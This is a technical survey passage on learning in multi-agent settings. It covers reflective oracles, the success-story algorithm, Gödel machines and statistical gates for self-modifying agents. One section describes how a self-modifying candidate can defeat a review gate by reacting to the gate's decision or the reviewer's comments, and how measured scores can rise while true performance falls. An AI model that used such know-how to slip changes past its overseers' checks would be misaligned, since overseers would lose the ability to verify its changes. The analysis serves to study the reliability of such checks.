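Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a negative result without assuming that the agents are Bayesian. They make the agents uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose the first agent in matching pennies earns a if both show heads, b if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Nature draws a and b at random from a continuous range before the first round, and only the first agent learns them. The second agent has private payoffs of the same kind for mismatches. For agents that care only about the current round, the argument is short:

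1. Suppose both agents forecast accurately. They can't both choose an action for certain, because one of them would foresee its loss and choose differently. At least one must randomise.
2. An agent that maximises its payoff randomises only if it is exactly indifferent. If the first agent expects heads with probability p, this means pa = (1 − p)b, or p = b/(a + b).
3. The forecast p can depend on the agent's initial beliefs and on past play, but not on the payoffs drawn. There are finitely many possible histories before any given round, so p can take only finitely many values. The probability that b/(a + b) exactly equals one of them is zero.

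The same holds for the second agent, so at least one agent forecasts badly in every round.

Foster and Young extend the result to agents that discount future rounds by any amount, however small. It holds for any learning rule that uses only observed actions, and for small random changes to the payoffs of any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action. With probability 1, the average squared error of some agent's forecasts doesn't go to zero, and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The frequencies of play may still look like an equilibrium to an outside observer, as they do under fictitious play in matching pennies.

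The argument assumes that agents optimise exactly. An agent willing to give up a small amount ε could randomise whenever the two actions were nearly equal in value, and such near-ties can easily arise by chance.

### A class that contains its own agents

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a class that includes every computable strategy. Ordinary programs are not enough, because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments in its prior. Their solution therefore gives both the agents and the environments access to an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult.

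The oracle answers questions about a program T that may toss coins and outputs 0, 1 or nothing. A query (T, x, p) asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The program may consult the oracle too, even about itself. A reflective oracle obeys two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

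In all other cases, it may answer at random with any odds.

This freedom avoids the usual paradox of self-reference. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. When q is below 1/2, the first rule requires q = 1, and when q is above 1/2, the second requires q = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, where neither rule applies.

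Now fix one reflective oracle, and take the class of all environments that a program can compute with coin tosses and this oracle. The class contains the Bayesian agents that reason about it, for the following reasons:

1. A program with the oracle can compute the mixture forecast. Some programs in the class may never produce an output, which leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1, but the oracle assigns the missing probability consistently.
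2. From this forecast, a program can compute the expected discounted reward of each action to any desired accuracy.
3. The agent must then choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary program that compared ever closer approximations would never finish if the values were equal. Instead, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If one action is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, any answer will do.

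The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle. An environment made up of a computable game and several such agents is also such a program, so it belongs to the class. If each agent's prior gives every member of the class positive probability, every prior contains a grain of truth.

This doesn't contradict either impossibility result. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies exist, but programs with the oracle usually can't compute them. The class therefore fails Nachbar's neutrality condition, which requires it to include deterministic versions of its randomised strategies. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range. With probability 1, no program can compute such a payoff even with the oracle, so their agents almost always fall outside the class.

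The solution also requires coordination, because all agents must use the same oracle, including the probabilities it uses to break ties between actions. It therefore fits the conservation law that Hart and Mas-Colell half seriously proposed for uncoupled dynamics.

### Convergence in unknown environments

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies to Bayesian agents in a repeated game if they know the game and that the others are Bayesian. For every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which every agent always plays an ε-best response, which earns within ε of the best available.

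A grain of truth may not be enough if the agents don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies as the example. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Each agent's prior makes it very likely that departing from its current pattern would bring zero reward forever. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, so each expects to do better by continuing than by risking a change. Yet each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Both agents learn to predict actual play accurately, but neither tests its false belief about what would happen if it played differently.

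An agent can avoid this by exploring. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment μ of the class

E[V\*(h) − V(h)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where h is the history up to round t, V(h) the value of the agent's policy from then on, and V\*(h) the highest value still achievable.

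If every agent is asymptotically optimal in this sense and can be computed with the oracle, each agent's environment, including the other agents, belongs to the class, so the guarantee holds for all of them at once. Leike and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0 and every agent, the probability that the agent's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1. This follows from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a gap of at least ε by the expected gap divided by ε. For example, if ten agents each have an expected gap of 0.001, all of them are within 0.1 of a best response with probability at least 90%.

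The theorem covers each round separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the agents eventually stay near equilibrium. If they left equilibrium in round t with probability 1/t, independently across rounds, the theorem's conclusion would still hold, but they would leave infinitely often. Their policies also don't have to settle on one equilibrium, and the agents don't need to respond well to histories that never occur.

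The outcome can also be bad for a reason unrelated to the other agents. The gap compares an agent's policy with the best policy still available, so if exploration leads the agent into a situation where every action earns zero forever, the gap is zero and the agent counts as playing a best response.

### Distance from practice

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce approximate answers that converge to the correct ones without ever indicating how close they are. Their program numbers all possible queries and searches for consistent answers. At stage k, it considers the first k queries, allows answers in multiples of 2^(−k), and checks them by running each program for k steps. If it can't extend its current answers consistently, it changes earlier ones.

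At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers, although the search doesn't have to visit them all. Ten steps are also too few for most useful programs. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but hope the possibility of approximation will lead to practical methods. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues this work and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

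### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents, whose beliefs are about whole universes that include the agent itself and how it learns. The agents described so far have beliefs about their environment but treat their own policy as outside it. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This suits an agent that may later change its own code, because it doesn't have to know its future policy in advance.

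The agent's expectations about itself can then influence its expectations about others. Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that considers the other's action independent of its own expects to earn more by defecting. Now suppose the agent believes that, whichever action it takes, the other will match it with probability c. It then expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 5/7.

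Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, since either agent could earn 5 by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a different equilibrium. If every agent's prior over universes contains a grain of truth, the agents converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then within ε of the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For instance, two agents that always cooperate never observe whether one's defection would coincide with the other's. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, which takes their true similarities into account.

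Embedded agents face the grain of truth problem too, since their universes may contain other embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with a Reflective Universal Inductor, a model that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same model. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones, so an agent using this prior initially expects other agents to be somewhat similar to itself.

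Meulemans and colleagues suggest that practical systems built on large pretrained models resemble these agents, since they also predict both actions and observations. But developers usually use the pretrained model only as a starting policy and then train it on rewards from past behaviour. The resulting agent doesn't use its predictions to anticipate how the other agents will change.

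## Self-modifying agents that undo changes which did not pay

An agent that can't predict how the others will change can still undo any of its own changes after which its rewards did not come faster. In 1996 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented such a method, designed for several self-modifying agents at once, and later called it the success-story algorithm. Its guarantee is unconditional but covers only rewards the agent has already received, and it can hold for every agent even when the group gains nothing.

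### The stack of past changes

An agent's policy may include the instructions by which the agent changes it. Let R(t) be the total reward the agent has received in its first t steps, where t never resets and includes the steps spent learning. Before each change to its policy, the agent copies the parts it will overwrite to a stack, a list from which it can remove only the newest entry.

At certain times, which Schmidhuber (1999), in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning*, calls checkpoints, the agent decides which changes to keep:

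1. If the stack holds no earlier checkpoint, the agent records the current time and total reward there and carries on.
2. Otherwise, it computes its average reward per step since the newest checkpoint on the stack, t′, and since the one before that, t″. If there is only one checkpoint, t″ is 0.
3. If the average since t′ is higher, the agent keeps all its changes, records the current checkpoint and carries on.
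4. If not, it undoes every change it has made since t′, removes t′ from the stack and goes back to the first step.

In symbols, the changes made since t′ survive if

[R(t) − R(t′)]/(t − t′) > [R(t) − R(t″)]/(t − t″).

Suppose an agent receives a reward of +1 per step in steps 1–10, −1 in steps 11–20 and +1 in steps 21–30, and has checkpoints at steps 10, 20 and 30. At step 10 it has nothing to test. At step 20 its average reward has been −1 since step 10 but 0 since the start, so it undoes the changes it made after step 10. At step 30 its average reward has been 1 since step 20 but 1/3 since the start, so it keeps the changes it made after step 20.

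A change gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward that comes after later changes. This suits self-modifying agents, because a change to the way an agent learns may raise reward only through the later changes it makes possible. But the agent observes only one result of each change, the average reward since it was made, and can't rerun its life without the change for comparison.

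*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes an earlier, stricter version in which the agent repeated the test after every instruction, except while it was running a program that modified its policy. The later version applies the test only at checkpoints because reward may arrive long after the change that caused it. This gives the agent time to collect delayed reward and make further changes before it judges the earlier ones.

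Nobody can predict how long the delays will be, so Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, let the policy choose the checkpoints. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, claims that agents learn to wait until their reward statistics are reliable. However, an agent that chooses its own checkpoints can also put off a test it would fail.

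### Why the guarantee holds whatever the others do

Let t₁ < t₂ < … < tᵥ be the earlier checkpoints still on the stack when the agent finishes a test at time t. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state that

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tᵥ)]/(t − tᵥ).

They call this the success-story criterion. Measured up to the present, reward has come faster since each surviving checkpoint than since any earlier one.

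The agent compares only two averages at a time, so it isn't obvious that the whole chain holds. The proof is by induction on the checkpoints. Call the time between two neighbouring checkpoints on the stack a stretch, with the first stretch starting at step 0. The claim is that the average reward rises from each stretch to the next:

1. When the agent records its first checkpoint, there is only one stretch, so there is nothing to prove.
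2. Suppose the claim holds after one checkpoint. At the next, the average since t″ is a weighted average of two numbers, the average from t″ to t′ and the average since t′. The test therefore passes exactly when reward has come faster since t′ than in the stretch before t′. In that case, the new stretch continues the rising sequence.
3. If the test fails, the agent removes t′. The remaining stretches still form a rising sequence, and the agent repeats the test with one checkpoint fewer. It stops when a test passes or no earlier checkpoint is left.

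The chain follows because the average since any surviving checkpoint covers only stretches faster than the one just before that checkpoint. Starting one stretch earlier adds a slower stretch, which lowers the average.

The proof uses only numbers that the agent has recorded, so it works for any sequence of rewards, including one produced by other agents that are rewriting themselves. Q-learning, by contrast, needs an environment with fixed rules. If each agent keeps its own stack and reward total, the criterion holds for each at its latest checkpoint.

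The proof holds even if the agent's changes had no effect on its rewards. If you plot the total reward at each checkpoint against time, join the points with straight lines, and pull a string tight under the curve from the start to the latest checkpoint, the string bends at the surviving checkpoints. You can do this with any such curve, so every sequence of rewards satisfies the criterion, although sometimes no checkpoints survive.

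Some of an agent's changes survive by chance even when none has any effect. Suppose the checkpoints are equally spaced and the rewards between them are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. By a classical result on random walks, an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n earlier checkpoints survive at the nth checkpoint. At the 1,000th checkpoint, about 6.5 would survive on average, each followed by apparently faster reward.

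### Experiments with several agents

In 1996 Schmidhuber illustrated the method with a neural network in which every connection was an agent. The network was fully recurrent, meaning its units could feed signals back to one another, so changing one connection could alter the signals that reached the others.

Schmidhuber and Jieyu Zhao later worked with fewer but more complex agents. Each agent's policy is a table of probabilities for instructions in a simple programming language. Some instructions move the agent or do arithmetic. Another raises the probability of a chosen instruction, so the agent can make its self-modifying instructions more or less likely. Another instruction ends a series of changes and sets how many rewards the agent must receive before the next checkpoint.

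Schmidhuber and colleagues report a task in which two of these agents depend on each other. The agents move around a 600 × 500 pixel area with obstacles, and each can sense only what is within 50 pixels in front of it. Agent A must find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B must then go through the door, find a second key and open a second door, which clears the way to the goal. The agent that touches the goal gets a reward of 5 and the other gets 3, so both benefit from cooperating but compete to get there first.

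At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60, to about 5,000 cycles. This is the mean of four simulations. The average over all the trials was about 7,700 cycles, so only a small share can have been nearly as long as the first ones.

Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task. This is evidence for the system as a whole but not for the undoing rule, since Q-learning differs from the system in other ways too. The agents also had help from instructions that detected their own key, the matching door and the goal, and let them turn towards these objects. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) criticises the use of such instructions in this line of work because the designer has to know in advance which objects will matter. It adds that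 their exact implementation was not published, which makes the results harder to check.

In the other experiment, from Zhao and Schmidhuber's *Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1996), three agents hunted each other. Each was both predator and prey, earning 1 for catching its prey and −1 for being caught. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that the stacks of all three tended to keep growing, because each agent received a lot of negative reward and found changes that made its long-term total less and less negative.

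This can't be true of all three agents over the same period. Every catch adds as much to one agent's total as it takes from another's, so the three totals always sum to zero and can't all be negative. The agents may well have become better at hunting and escaping, but growing stacks don't prove it, because stacks also tend to grow when rewards are random.

### Two satisfied agents whose rewards sum to zero

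Suppose the agent with checkpoints at steps 10, 20 and 30, now called A, is playing a zero-sum game against an agent B with the same checkpoints. B receives a reward of −1 per step in steps 1–10, +1 in steps 11–20 and −1 in steps 21–30, and the rewards keep alternating every ten steps. The table shows which earlier checkpoints survive each test.

| Step | A's total reward | A's surviving checkpoints | B's total reward | B's surviving checkpoints |
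|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| 20 | 0 | none | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | none | 0 | 10, 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | −10 | 10 |

At step 30 both agents satisfy the criterion, each with a surviving change. A has earned 1 per step since step 20, compared with an average of 1/3 over its whole life, and B has averaged 0 since step 10, compared with −1/3. But their rewards add up to zero at every step, so the group has gained nothing.

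B's change survives only because B did so badly in its first ten steps. At the time of the test, B has been losing 1 per step for the last ten steps. If the rewards go on alternating, B's change from step 10 survives forever, and both agents have a surviving change at steps 30, 50, 70 and so on. Neither agent's reward settles or shows any upward trend.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two agents have to measure their success from different dates. If they shared a surviving checkpoint, A's average reward since then would have to be higher than its lifetime average. B's averages are the negatives of A's, so B's average since then would be lower than its lifetime average, and B would fail its test.

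The guarantees of no-regret learners combine into a statement about the group, because regret compares what an agent earned with what other actions would have earned against the same moves by the other agents. The success-story criterion compares an agent's reward in different periods, when the other agents may have behaved differently, so it doesn't imply that any agent is playing a best response or that the group is near any kind of equilibrium. If all the agents received the same reward, a surviving checkpoint would at least mean that the whole group has earned reward faster since then.

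### Blaming the wrong change

An agent can also undo a good change because of something another agent did. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until its first checkpoint, at step 100. It then makes a change that adds 0.2 per step, but at the same moment another agent makes a change that lowers the first agent's reward by 0.5 per step. At step 200 the first agent has averaged 0.7 since step 100 and 0.85 over its whole life, so it undoes its change. Its reward then falls to 0.5 per step.

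If the agent makes the same change again right after step 200, the change will fail the next test too, because the agent's lifetime average still includes the first 100 steps. The agent can keep the change only after a long enough period of lower reward has brought that average below 0.7. It can keep a harmful change in the same way. If its own change lowers its reward by 0.2 per step and the other agent's change raises it by 0.5, the agent averages 1.3 and keeps its change, although it would have earned 1.5 without that change.

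An opponent can therefore make the agent undo its latest changes, good or bad, by lowering its reward until the next checkpoint. If all the other agents keep improving at the agent's expense, so that its reward falls steadily whatever it does, every test fails and the agent returns to its original policy at each checkpoint. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense in such an environment.

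No experiment described here measures how often agents attribute poor results to the wrong change, but tests with a single agent show what happens when its task changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues had a program search a maze for a growing set of goals, adjusting its search after each success. With each version at its best learning rate, adding the rule for undoing changes cut the total search from about 1.8 million steps to about 0.9 million. At the end, the version with the rule had 63 policy modifications left, compared with 996 without it. The rule mostly removed adjustments that were too specific to earlier goals.

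Results from a small, unrefereed reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, are less favourable. The goal in a five-by-five maze moves three times, and the agent's changes are ordinary gradient steps. Each move lowered the reward for a while, and under the strict rule this set off a chain of failed tests that emptied the stack. The agent therefore had to collect at least 200 steps of data before testing a change. Across ten random starts, it reached the goal in about 83% of the late trials with the rule and 70% without it, but in 100% when it started afresh for each goal.

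A change in one agent can lower another agent's reward, just as moving the goal can, but it may happen at any time. Each agent that responds by undoing its own changes then alters the other agents' surroundings again.

### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion holds at a checkpoint and describes only the history up to then, so it doesn't guarantee that a surviving change will stay useful. Until the next checkpoint, the agent assumes that a change which has seemed useful so far will remain so, and Schmidhuber and colleagues stress that every change remains subject to later tests. They also note that no method can guarantee that reward per fixed interval will keep rising in every environment. The criterion avoids this problem by comparing averages that all run up to the present, and by dropping any checkpoint that no longer fits.

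The joint state needn't settle either, because the criterion allows agents to keep changing forever. In the later experiments, the designers kept every instruction's probability above a small minimum so that the agents would never stop trying new changes. An agent that never changes itself also satisfies the criterion, because it has nothing to undo.

The agent also has to try a change before it can judge it, and undoing the change doesn't recover the reward lost in the meantime or reverse what the other agents did in response. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine avoids such trials by making a change only after proving that it is worthwhile.

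## Self-modifying agents that test or prove a change before adopting it

The success-story algorithm needs no assumption about the other agents, because it only measures rewards that have already arrived. An agent that judges a change before making it has to predict the change's effects, so it must assume something about the environment. A proof relies on true axioms about the environment, and a statistical test usually relies on the environment staying the same.

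### Proving that a change is worthwhile

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial software interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware moves from one state to the next
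- the machine's own initial program
- which inputs count as reward, and what each operation costs
- how the environment may react to the machine's outputs
- the machine's utility, for example the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.

The proof searcher runs programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom or a valid inference from earlier lines, so they can't write an invalid proof. Each program also prepares a candidate program that could rewrite the software. The machine runs the candidate as soon as a proof ends in a target theorem, which states that running the candidate now leads to higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The candidate may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

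Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine never accepts a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. This is because leaving the software unchanged includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite leads to a utility of 5, but the unmodified software would soon find another that leads to 8, after subtracting the utility lost by searching. Leaving the software alone is then worth 8, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false and no proof of it exists. The optimality result holds only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method. The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some artificial environments it would never prove any target theorem.

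The environment may react to the machine's outputs, so it can contain other self-modifying agents. But the machine's proofs are only as reliable as its axioms about those agents. If the axioms allow the others to react in any way, hardly any rewrite is provably useful, because the others might respond by cutting off all reward, but more specific axioms may be false.

In the earlier example, two agents each chose 0 or 1, and each earned 1 while both chose 0. Suppose each is a Gödel machine with an axiom that the other always chooses 0. Each deduces that switching to 1 would raise its reward to 2, so both switch and earn nothing. If a machine then adds what it has observed to its axioms, its axioms will contradict each other. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could "prove" that any rewrite is an improvement.

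Suppose instead that each machine has the true axiom that the other runs the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Neither can then prove that switching to 1 helps, because the other would switch too. Both keep earning 1, and they would need random draws or different inputs to earn 2. In general, one Gödel machine's complete axioms about another would have to cover what the other will prove, which depends on the other's axioms about the first machine. Bayesian agents face the same regress in the grain of truth problem.

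### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. A candidate program runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. (Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that scores 0, the same as the current program, or rejects one that scores 1.

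The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Randomizing the gate doesn't help, because if it erred with probability at most 1/3 on every candidate, a program could go through all the gate's possible random choices, find the more probable decision and always decide correctly.

A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a bad change, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. Proving an improvement under this score requires proving that the current program does not output 1, which may be impossible if the program runs forever.

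An appendix extends the theorem to groups of agents. In its model, one agent proposes changes, another reviews them, and a third passes messages and applies updates. Updates replace only the proposing agent. A single program can simulate the whole group, so the argument carries over if some replacements make the group succeed and others make it fail. The harmful candidate has to respond to the gate's decision, which it could do by asking the reviewer, learning from past decisions or reading the reviewer's comments. The construction fails if the proposing agent has no information about the gate. That would be hard to ensure when several self-modifying agents share a gate, because every decision about one agent's change could inform the others.

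A gate can avoid this problem by measuring only what each candidate does in its first T steps. If it considers a limited number of candidates, it can then find an improvement in the measured score whenever one is among them. The candidate that runs the gate on itself now fails, because the gate takes more than T steps. The same method works in an interactive environment if the number of steps, the possible actions and the possible observations are finite, the environment's reactions are computable, and the agent has limited computing time per step. Other agents could be part of that environment if the gate had their code and their computing time were limited too. But an exact test has to consider every possible course of events, and there may be 10²⁰ of them with ten possible observations per step and 20 steps.

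Even an exact test can mislead if it stops too early. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a chain of updates, illustrated here with ten tasks. The first version of the agent solves all ten, but it exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. With each update, the agent learns to solve one task quickly and stops solving another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate accepts every update without any candidate trying to deceive it.

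### Testing a change on a sample

Most gates test a change on a sample of data instead. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study how such tests fail when an agent can enlarge the set of predictors it chooses from. Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever this improves its results on the data it has. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels, even random ones, at 100 different points, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

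Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a set of predictors, for example by its VC dimension, the largest number of points the set can label in every possible way. They prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning from limited data, whatever the data distribution, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself has bounded capacity. Their gate therefore accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by a margin τ and the capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

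If the cap is low enough and the validation sample large enough, the validation error of every reachable predictor is within τ/2 of its true error. A drop of more than τ in validation error then implies a drop in true error, so every change the gate accepts lowers the true error. But Wang and colleagues assume that all the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the agent makes one kind of change at a time, unless the cap covers combinations of changes. A second agent that influences the data violates the first assumption, as it did for the retrained predictors.

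### Gains on failed tasks and changes elsewhere

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study language-model agents that edit their own harness in response to failures. An edit that fixes failed tasks may break tasks the agent used to solve, so their gate considers both. (It is called "Two-Gate", like the gate of Wang and colleagues, but the rules are different.)

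Let J be the agent's average expected reward over its users' tasks, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let Z be the current version's failure rate. L is the contribution of the failed tasks, which equals Z times the average change in reward on them. D is the average size of the change in expected reward, up or down, on the other tasks. A task that the agent sometimes fails counts partly in each group. Then

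J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D,

because in the worst case every change on the other tasks is a loss. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and an edit raises its average reward on those by 0.25, so L is 0.075. If D is 0.04, the edit can cost at most 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 elsewhere, and the overall gain is at least 0.047.

The gate has only estimates of these numbers. It accepts an edit if the estimate of L is at least τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and

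Δ = τ − ε(L) − (1 − Ẑ + ε(Z))·(δ + ε(D)) > 0,

where Ẑ is the estimated failure rate and each ε bounds an estimation error. Δ is the certified gain. In the example, with τ = 0.075 and δ = 0.04, estimation errors that lower the bound by 0.017 in total leave a certified gain of 0.03.

Errors that small would require a very large number of runs. Cai and colleagues illustrate the limits of their gate with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 recorded tasks and 20,000 runs of each version on every task. At a failure rate of 30%, their formulas imply about 96 million runs for a single test, and the errors would still lower the bound by about 0.19. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reducing them to 0.017 would take more than 100 times as many tasks and more than 100 times as many runs per task.

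A simpler gate that Cai and colleagues tried on a benchmark of Python problems was also conservative. They generated 288 candidate edits, aiming for L of at least 0.05 and D of at most 0.5. In a separate evaluation, 95 candidates appeared to meet this target, but the gate accepted only two, because it required confidence bounds from 48 validation tasks to meet the target. The target itself was loose, because changes of 0.5 elsewhere could outweigh the gain of 0.05 unless an agent fails at least 90% of its tasks.

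### How certified gains add up

Cai and colleagues prove that the certified gains of successive edits add up. If the gate's error probabilities over K steps sum to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β

J(final) − J(initial) ≥ the sum of Δ over all accepted edits.

The proof is short. With probability at least 1 − β, every accepted edit has a true gain of at least its Δ. Rejected edits change nothing, so the true gains of the accepted edits add up to the total change in J. The steps don't have to be independent. For example, if each of ten steps has an error probability of 0.005, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%.

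This also limits how often the agent can change. If it starts with an average reward of 0.7 and every accepted edit has a certified gain of at least 0.03, it can accept at most ten edits, because J can't exceed 1. After that, its code no longer changes. Without a minimum gain, it could go on accepting ever smaller improvements.

An agent may stop well before it runs out of possible improvements. The gate counts the full allowed change δ as a loss, so it can't certify any edit once J reaches 1 − (1 − Z)δ, or slightly earlier because of estimation errors. With δ = 0.04 and a failure rate of 2%, this limit is about 0.96. Another rule from Cai and colleagues subtracts only measured losses, so it can certify improvements above this limit. But smaller gains take more runs to verify. If the agent is a distance u from a perfect score, the number of runs any reliable gate needs grows at least in proportion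 to 1/u in the worst case.

### When another agent shifts the tasks

The theorem assumes that the distribution of tasks is the same whichever version of the agent is in use. Cai and colleagues also prove an extension to changing tasks, using the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of tasks. For example, if 5% of tasks change from one type to another, the distance is 0.05.

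If η(k) is the distance between the task distributions at steps k and k + 1, the guarantee becomes

J(final) − J(initial) ≥ sum of Δ − sum of η(k),

where each J uses the tasks of its own time. The shift has a coefficient of 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so replacing a share η of the tasks can lower the average reward by at most η.

Suppose that one agent adopts an edit with a certified gain of 0.03, and a second agent's edit then shifts the first agent's tasks by 0.05. The guarantee falls to 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the first agent's J may end up 0.02 lower than before its edit. For example, suppose both versions of the first agent solve 60% of the tasks, only the new version solves another 3%, and neither solves the rest. The edit raises J from 0.60 to 0.63. If the second agent's edit then replaces 5% of the tasks, all of which both versions solved, with tasks that neither solves,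 J falls to 0.58.

In this example the edit is still worth keeping, because the old version would now score only 0.55. But a shift can turn a good edit into a bad one. Suppose the edit fixes one type of task that makes up 5% of the total and breaks another that makes up 2%. If the second agent's edit replaces all the tasks of the first type with tasks of the second, the first edit fixes nothing and breaks 7%. This is the worst case for a shift of that size, because each version's score can change by at most 0.05, so the gain can fall no lower than 0.03 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.07.

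| Comparison | Guaranteed difference in J |
|---|---|
| New version against old version, both on the old tasks | +0.03 |
| New version on the new tasks against old version on the old tasks | −0.02 |
| New version against old version, both on the new tasks | −0.07 |

An agent's own edits can also change its tasks, as when users bring harder problems to an agent that has improved. Cai and colleagues bound the total shift by the sum of this effect and the changes from outside. They point out that if an agent knows an upper limit b on its own effect in advance, it can allow for that effect by accepting only edits with a certified gain above b. A second agent's edits would count as outside changes. The same check would work for them, but the first agent would need to know in advance how far the second's next edit could shift its tasks, because data collected after the shift would come too late.

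Even measuring a shift afterwards takes a lot of data. An agent that sorts its tasks into ten categories needs about 38,000 tasks from each distribution to estimate the shift to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, according to Cai and colleagues' formula. The estimate also misses any shift within a category.

Larger groups need weaker coupling, as in the small-gain theorem. Suppose that in each round every one of n agents adopts an edit with a certified gain of g, and each edit shifts every other agent's tasks enough to reduce that agent's gain by at most η. Each agent's guaranteed change per round is then g − (n − 1)η. With g = 0.03, this is positive for two agents if η is below 0.03, but for ten agents η must be below about 0.0033.

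The shifts also remove the limit on how often an agent can change. If every certified gain is at least g, the number of accepted edits is at most (1 − J(initial) + sum of η(k))/g, and this bound grows without limit if the shifts continue. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and take turns switching their choice. If each agent treats the other's choice as its task, each switch has a true gain of 1 and shifts the other agent's tasks by 1. Over a full cycle, each agent is guaranteed a net gain of 1 − 1 = 0 per switch, and its actual net gain is also 0, although both agents keep adopting real improvements forever.

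This example treats the other agent's choice as part of the task because the reward depends on it. In more complicated cases, the guarantee's usefulness depends on how much of the other agent the task includes. If a task includes the version of the other agent's code, every edit to that code shifts the tasks by the maximum distance of 1, which makes the guarantee useless. If it includes only what the other agent does, the shift is at most the probability that the edit changes its behaviour, so the guarantee is most useful when edits rarely do.

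### What extra agents can add

Agents don't interfere in this way if they work on the same task separately and the user keeps only one answer. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that picking the best of several agents' answers can achieve exactly as much as the best single agent could, though extra agents may reach that level sooner. The proof doesn't cover agents that build on each other's work, which might still achieve something that none could alone.

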